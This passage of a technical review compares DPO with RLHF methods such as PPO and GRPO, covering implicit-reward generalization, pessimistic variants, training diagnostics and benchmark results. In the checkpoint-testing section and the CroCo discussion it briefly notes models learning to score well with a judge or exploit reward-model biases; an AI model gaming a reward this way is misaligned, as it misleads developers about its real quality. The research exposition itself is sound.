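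Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit rewards on three preference datasets, using three models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. The two did about equally well on held-out pairs from the same dataset, where the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 points on average and by up to 7 points. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was 3.6 points ahead on pairs from that dataset but 2.0 points behind on pairs from other datasets.

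The difference affected later training when Lin and colleagues continued DPO on new responses from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the weakness to the implicit reward's reliance on specific words. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the hidden state at the end of a response, which tends to capture the response's meaning. The implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of individual tokens, so raising it for one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase with different tokens unchanged, or even lower it.

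They trained both kinds of reward to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had reversed the implicit reward's ranking of the paraphrases. The next table shows accuracy on ordinary preference data, averaged over six models.

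| Training data | Test responses | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics responses | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

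The third row favors the implicit reward, but Lin and colleagues found the opposite on similar material. They also trained on UltraFeedback, and their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 71.7% with the implicit reward and 83.0% with the explicit one on the reasoning problems in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The evidence that implicit rewards handle changes in wording badly is more consistent than the evidence on how they handle changes of subject.

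### Pessimistic remedies

A *pessimistic* method assumes that a response is bad until the data give good evidence otherwise. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) introduces one such method, χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. This changes $\beta\log\rho$ in the DPO loss to $\beta(\log\rho + \rho)$, where ρ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. An overrated response therefore gains much less probability than it would in DPO. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 makes a response 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model in DPO, but only 7.9 times as likely in χPO.

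The guarantee for χPO depends on a coverage number,

$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

averaged over prompts, where $\pi^*$ is the policy to match and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the training responses. Suppose A and B each make up 49% of the responses in a dataset, and C and D 1% each. For a policy that always answers A, the number is about 2. For one that always answers D, it is 100. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst policy, so poor coverage of D weakens it even if nobody wants D.

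However, χPO's guarantee holds only if the training responses come from the reference model. In a test with three possible answers, Barla and colleagues used a reference model that almost always gave a bad answer, while 93% of the responses in the data were the best one. χPO treated the evidence for the best answer as unreliable and chose a worse one. UltraFeedback also breaks this assumption, because its responses come from many models. Çağatan and Akgün say they could not reproduce χPO's published results.

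Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, doesn't require knowing where the responses came from. It divides the pairs into two or more subsets and trains a small set of extra weights on each, using a version of the DPO loss that targets slightly smaller margins. When generating, it scores a response by the lowest probability that any of the resulting models gives it, after a correction for each prompt, so a response that only one model overrates stays rare. For example, if three models give a response 60%, 5% and 2%, PEPO uses 2%.

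The theorem guarantees that PEPO comes close to any policy the data cover well, given enough pairs. It makes several assumptions:

- there are finitely many prompts and responses, and the policy can set each probability freely;
- preferences follow Bradley-Terry, with rewards in a fixed range;
- both responses in a pair come from the same distribution, although nobody has to know what it is.

The number of pairs required grows exponentially with the range of rewards and in proportion to the square of the number of possible responses. For 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that square is $10^{1000}$, so the theorem is no use for deciding how large a real dataset should be. The large experiments also applied the rule token by token, which only approximates the method in the theorem.

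In experiments with enough subsets, PEPO's win rate rose and then leveled off instead of falling. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting Llama model, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with an added supervised term. However, PEPO must run all its models to generate an answer, and it does not produce a single set of weights for further training.

### What each curve can reveal

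The loss is good for finding faults in the training setup. If it stays at 0.693, the model is learning nothing from the pairs. If validation loss rises while training loss falls, the implicit reward is becoming overconfident or the model is memorizing pairs. Neither curve shows when to stop training. In Barla and colleagues' runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the highest win rate, and checkpoints with higher validation loss often gave better answers.

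Scaling up the margins can raise held-out loss without changing accuracy. If 70 of 100 held-out pairs have a margin of 1 and 30 have a margin of −1, the loss is 0.61. Multiplying every margin by 5 raises the loss to 1.51, while accuracy stays at 70%.

The **reward margin** measures how far training has separated the two responses, and therefore how much signal is left, but not whether the separation improved the model's answers. In Fu and Xue's runs with 10% flipped labels, the margin kept widening during training, even though the third round produced a worse model than the second. The margin also scales with beta and returns to zero whenever the reference model changes, so comparing margins between runs can be misleading.

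**Reward accuracy** on held-out pairs shows whether what the model learned carries over to new pairs of the same kind. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between DPO's win rate and either this accuracy or the loss. In an extreme example, Razin and colleagues trained a model on pairs of routes through a graph, where only the preferred route was valid, meaning that it visited every point once and returned to the start. The implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model could not generate any valid routes.

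The **KL divergence** measures how far the policy has moved on its own responses. DPO does not sample during training, so developers have to generate responses separately and average the log-ratios. A sudden rise is a reason to inspect the model, but developers cannot tell from KL alone whether the policy has moved in a good or bad direction, as Policies 2 and 3 show. A single KL limit would not work for every model, because in Çağatan and Akgün's entropy runs, values that were harmless for the 1B and 6.9B models coincided with severe over-optimization in the 2.8B model.

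Many developers also track the log-probability of the preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose at first as this log-probability fell, and declined only after it had fallen further, so a small drop is not a reason to stop training.

### Testing the checkpoints

Barla and colleagues consider it impossible to monitor answer quality during training. It is certainly slower than reading a loss curve, but developers can save checkpoints and test them afterwards:

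1. Save about ten checkpoints, including the reference model, with several from the first quarter of the epoch.
2. Have each one answer the same 500 or more prompts from outside the training data, with the same sampling settings, and estimate its KL divergence from those answers.
3. Ask judges to compare each answer with the reference model's, without telling them which model wrote which. Randomize the order and control for length. If a model labeled the training pairs, use a different judge.
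4. Include tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, and measure accuracy separately.
5. Plot win rate and accuracy against the square root of the KL divergence, and look for a peak.

If the win rate rises while accuracy falls, the model may be learning to score well with the judge. If both fall as KL grows, an earlier checkpoint is probably better. Detecting a small decline takes well over 500 prompts, or several training runs. Developers should also retest the chosen checkpoint on new prompts, because the best of ten noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

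## How DPO's training compares with RLHF

Both DPO and RLHF can over-optimize, so over-optimization alone does not show which method trains better models. Debates about which is better often mix three comparisons: which policy each method would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimization, how quickly and reliably training reaches it, and how many labeled preference pairs each method needs. A method can be better on one of these and worse on another. Many recent experiments also replace RLHF's reward model with a program that checks answers, so they test reinforcement learning in general rather than RLHF specifically.

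### One prompt, one training step

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, each with its own softmax score, and the dataset contains one pair for that prompt, with A preferred to D.

A DPO step raises A's score and lowers D's by the same amount, without the model generating any responses. The step doesn't use B or C, so their probabilities change only because all four must sum to 1.

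In an RLHF step, the model writes new responses and the reward model scores them. With GRPO, the model writes a group of $N$ responses to the same prompt, and the *advantage* of each is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the model writes responses A, A, B and C, with rewards of 6, 6, 3 and 9, the average reward is 6. C has an advantage of 3, B has −3 and A has 0, so only the scores of B and C change. PPO works similarly but compares each response with the critic's estimate instead of a group average.

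| Response | Reward | Probability at the start | After the DPO step | After the RLHF step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| B | 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| C | 9 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| D | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Average reward | | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

In the table, each step raises one softmax score by 0.6 and lowers another by 0.6. RLHF gains more here because the model happened to write C, which is missing from the preference data. If the reward model had overrated C, the same step would have made a bad response more likely. But DPO can learn from a good response that the model would almost never write.

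The methods also differ in what happens when a model drifts into bad output. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) varied the strength of the KL penalty and measured how often a model's output had the required format. With a weak penalty, models trained with offline DPO often broke the format, because the pairs gave no feedback on most of the completions whose probabilities were changing. GRPO gave a reward of −1 to each badly formatted output the model wrote during training, which pushed the model back toward the format.

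### RLHF's own weak gradients

If all four responses in the group had earned a reward of 6, every advantage would have been 0 and the RLHF step would have changed nothing. In this simple setting, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the score of response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. The gradient is small whenever the responses that the model tends to write earn nearly the same reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that low reward variance makes RLHF slow however accurate the reward model is. A reward model could rank A to D perfectly but give them rewards a hundred times closer together, and the gradients would be a hundred times smaller. A more accurate reward model can therefore be a worse teacher. A reward model that works well for one language model can also work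 badly for another, since the two write different responses.

When answers can be checked, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight answers will all be wrong about 85% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from that group under GRPO. Online DPO has the same problem because it needs a right and a wrong answer to form a pair. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and chat together, they had to skip roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch. Offline DPO can avoid this by taking the correct answer from another source.

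DPO's training signal on a stored pair shrinks as the reward margin grows, regardless of how good the model's own responses are. RLHF's signal shrinks as the reward model's scores for those responses converge, which may happen because the responses are all good or all bad, or because the reward model is too coarse to capture their differences.

### What an update costs

DPO updates take less compute. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, point out that generating responses during training, which DPO avoids, is usually slow. Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 graphics processors only to generate responses and another 32 for training. DPO also needs less memory per prompt than GRPO, because it trains on two responses instead of a whole group.

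How much the extra compute improves accuracy depends on the model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning and used two processors instead of one. It raised accuracy by 26.8 points, compared with 23.2 for supervised fine-tuning and 17.9 for DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, it used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods and improved accuracy slightly less than DPO did.

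A compromise, which Lanchantin and colleagues call semi-online DPO, is to generate responses in large batches with a copy of the model that is updated only occasionally. The processors can then generate many responses in parallel while training continues. Reinforcement learning also often uses slightly outdated responses, partly because the fast software that generates text does not exactly reproduce the model in training. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can collapse when the responses are too outdated.

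### Which policy each method aims at

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes flexible networks. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens when the networks are not flexible enough. They assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and judge each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy network express the optimal policy? | Result |
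|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No | Either can win, unless both networks can express exactly the same rewards, in which case they tie |

When only the policy network is too limited, RLHF still learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can express. DPO finds the policy whose implicit rewards best fit the comparisons, and that policy may have a lower true reward. Online DPO does not always close this gap, even with a sampler designed to speed up convergence. When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimizes the wrong reward, while DPO can fit the optimal policy directly. When RLHF and DPO perform equally well, online DPO can do better than both.

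It is debatable which row best describes real training. Early RLHF systems sometimes paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so the reward model may have been the weak point. But the policy has the harder task. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy must choose each token according to the rewards of all the ways the response might continue. Shi and colleagues therefore expect a policy to fall short more easily than a reward model of the same size.

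They tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, but lost when they trained only the last part of the reward model. RLHF also lost under both restrictions, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. The results match the theory, but the restrictions were artificial, so the experiment does not show which one matters in larger systems.

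With limited data, the KL penalty creates another difference between DPO and RLHF. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove that every policy RLHF can reach also minimizes DPO's loss, but that other policies do too. For example, suppose a response is missing from the data and the reference model gives it zero probability. A policy that gives this response 90% probability can still minimize DPO's loss, but RLHF rules that policy out because its KL penalty would be infinite.

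### How exact DPO can reverse a preference

The three-response example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* is a case where only the policy is too limited. Responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}$$

Any change in θ that makes response 1 more likely makes response 2 less likely. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response starts with probability one third. The implicit rewards of the three responses are βθ, −βθ and 0, plus a shared constant.

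Response 1 beats response 3 in 73% of their comparisons, which pushes θ up. Response 2 usually beats both of the others, so comparisons involving it push θ down. DPO settles at the value of θ where these effects balance. If comparisons of 1 with 3 are frequent enough, that value is positive and the policy favors response 1 over response 2, even though response 2 is better. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not change this.

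RLHF learns the three rewards separately, so with unlimited data it does not matter how often each pair appears. Around θ = 0, raising θ moves probability from response 2 to response 1, which changes the policy's average reward at a rate of (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so RLHF lowers θ. At β = 1, RLHF's optimum gives the best response a probability of 66%, compared with 48% under DPO even when all pairs are equally common.

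The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable correction to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty restricts these corrections to changes in reward that would not affect RLHF's choice of policy when beta is large. In the example, the correction must be the same for responses 1 and 2. The true rewards then split into a part that the policy can express and a part that the corrections absorb:

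$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\,0.5,\,0) + (1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$$

AuxDPO settles at θ = −0.5/β, whatever the proportions of the pairs. It matches RLHF closely only when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference model. At β = 1, it gives the best response a probability of 51%.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, from 25.4% to 39.3%, while DPO raised it to 27.1%. With training pairs made from MMLU-Pro's own questions, AuxDPO reached 52.0% and DPO reached 46.6%. The main experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants but not with RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO closes the gap with RLHF in practice.

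### How many comparisons each method needs

RLHF can also have an advantage when both networks are flexible enough but data are limited. Shi and colleagues proved this for a task in which the model writes two tokens. Each token has $d$ features, but the reward is *sparse*: it depends on only $k$ features of the first token, plus one feature of the second. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in the learned reward differences is of order

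$$\frac{k\log d}{n} \;\text{ for RLHF} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, $k\log d$ is about 69, so RLHF needs about 1/14 as many comparisons as DPO for the same error, ignoring constants. The reward model has to identify only the $k$ features that affect the reward. DPO's policy must choose the first token partly based on the expected reward from the second. That expectation depends on the reference model and can involve all $d$ features.

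This advantage is hard to obtain in practice. RLHF reaches the rate above only if it searches for the best set of $k$ features, which quickly becomes infeasible. A more practical method, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients, has a weaker guarantee of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO cannot do better than $d/n$ also requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^2$, or about a million comparisons in this example. With a million comparisons, the practical method's guarantee is 0.008 and DPO's error is 0.001, so the theorem does not show that practical reward learning would have a lower error than DPO.

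RLHF's advantage also shrinks when the reward is less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fine-tuned reward model relied on 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. At 5%, $k$ would be 50 and the advantage would fall from 14 times to about 3 times.

They also trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, once as an ordinary reward model and once with DPO. The fewer the comparisons, the more the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward. This supports the claim that reward models need less data, but does not show that sparsity is the reason.

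### When judging is easier than writing

It is puzzling that RLHF should beat DPO on the same data, because a reward model cannot contain more information about the judges' preferences than its training data do, and new responses from the policy add no human judgments. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that under exact optimization the two methods have the same optimum if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards.

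They then compared online and offline DPO in experiments that kept other factors as similar as possible. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, and gave the reward model the same size, starting point and data as the policy. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. Both versions used the same loss and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same when they used less data, and a second epoch of offline DPO did not close it.

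Swamy and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a planner has to know the right turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward model will be fairly accurate early on. RLHF then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all the policies the network can express.

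If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. In one test, the model wrote summaries of only two words, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary the model reproduces in order. Online training brought no improvement there. To judge by this measure, a network would have to have learned the reference summary, and it could then write that summary itself. Swamy and colleagues also found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as larger ones.

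The results of both tests have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement, and a reward model has no access to the reference summary of a new post, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. Swamy and colleagues did rule out one alternative, that online training helps by supplying more training examples. When they nearly tripled the number of prompts, the win rate barely changed.

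The online version also used the DPO loss, so the experiments don't test whether PPO's updates are better than DPO's. They support using a separate reward model to judge fresh responses, which both RLHF and online DPO can do.

### The comparisons of 2024

Two 2024 studies shaped the view that PPO is stronger than DPO. In one, Xu, Fu and colleagues compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming. Their iterative version of DPO repeatedly trained the model on its own new responses.

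| Test | Model | Supervised | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward | Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory problems | Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests | Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of dialogue comparisons and DPO's in 30%. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its answers were much less helpful. The difference was greatest in programming, where tests checked whether each program worked. After one epoch of DPO on CodeContests, the model mostly wrote meaningless code.

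PPO's results depended on careful tuning. With a basic setup, PPO lowered the score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* similarly concludes from its review of earlier work that PPO generally performs better but needs more such techniques.

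Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They trained Tulu 2 13B with both methods on the same pairs from five datasets, using up to 60,908 pairs from each. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks, grouped by skill, was 0.7 points higher. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more. Across 14 datasets, the DPO models' average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

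A better reward model improved PPO's overall performance only slightly. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose from 62.2 to 62.8.

### Newer comparisons and the case for DPO

Xu's and Ivison's studies both compared PPO with DPO trained on offline data, though Xu's also included an iterative version of DPO. Defenders of DPO can argue that much of PPO's advantage comes from training on fresh responses from the model, which DPO can also do. Lanchantin and colleagues' results on chat support this. In their experiments, a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the responses during training, and GPT-4o judged the final answers.

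| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, model refreshed every 5 steps | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, model refreshed every step | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO closed the whole gap between offline DPO and GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 and about three quarters of it on Arena-Hard. In the mathematics experiments, it roughly matched GRPO. These results fit Swamy and colleagues' finding that fresh responses and a separate judge can help without changing the loss. They fit less well with the 2024 programming results, where iterative DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

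Fresh data do not always help. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training in several languages, offline DPO raised EuroLLM-9B's average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO left it within 0.2 points of where it started. *CroCo* suggests that a model trained online learns to exploit the biases of a separate reward model. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model and saw large gains, so the reward model's quality on the task probably matters too.

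In Li's comparison, the gap between GRPO and DPO depended heavily on the test. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% with the best version of GRPO and 49.1% with DPO. On the harder MATH benchmark, the scores were 26.6% and 26.5%. Li attributes the GSM8K gap largely to answer format, since answers to that test earned credit only if they were in the expected form. Li did no reinforcement learning runs above 1.5 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether the gap persists in larger models.

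DPO can also score higher than GRPO. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tuned a model that writes plans for another system, which completed 21% of its instructions when the model was tuned with DPO and 18% with GRPO. The paper suggests that DPO suits this task because choosing between plans is naturally a pairwise problem, but a difference this small could also be noise.

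The other arguments for DPO are that it takes little compute and trains stably. In Li's study, two other versions of GRPO scored only 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, so choosing a poor reinforcement learning method could lower the score by far more than the 8.9 points that separated DPO from the best one.

DPO loses some of this stability when training is online. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw online training diverge suddenly, and had to change an optimizer setting to reduce the risk. On math tasks, responses could become extremely short if the reference model stayed fixed. Both online DPO and GRPO also made the model's next-token choices much less varied.

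Changing the loss seems to help less than changing the data. Li tested 19 alternatives to the DPO loss at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each, and none did significantly better than DPO. SimPO did significantly worse, by 11.5 points. But at 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9%, so a ranking of losses on a small model may not hold for a larger one.

### What open models use

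Recent open models are often trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning, in either order. DPO comes first in Olmo 3 and Thomson, and second in Apertus 1.5. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* describes GRPO as the most common method for the reinforcement learning stage.

Developers who choose DPO still have to decide which variant and training settings to use. For Apertus, Xu and colleagues tested offline, length-normalized and online DPO with different learning rates, betas and batch sizes, and compared ways of combining offline and online training.

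The order of training can matter as much as the algorithm. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the order in which they trained on mathematics and chat, using online DPO for both.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 62.8 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 71.9 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 65.6 |

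Training on chat last erased the gains in mathematics, while training on mathematics last kept most of them and still improved the chat score. The algorithm was the same throughout, so readers who compare DPO in one stage with reinforcement learning in another can easily mistake an effect of the rewards or their order for an effect of the method.
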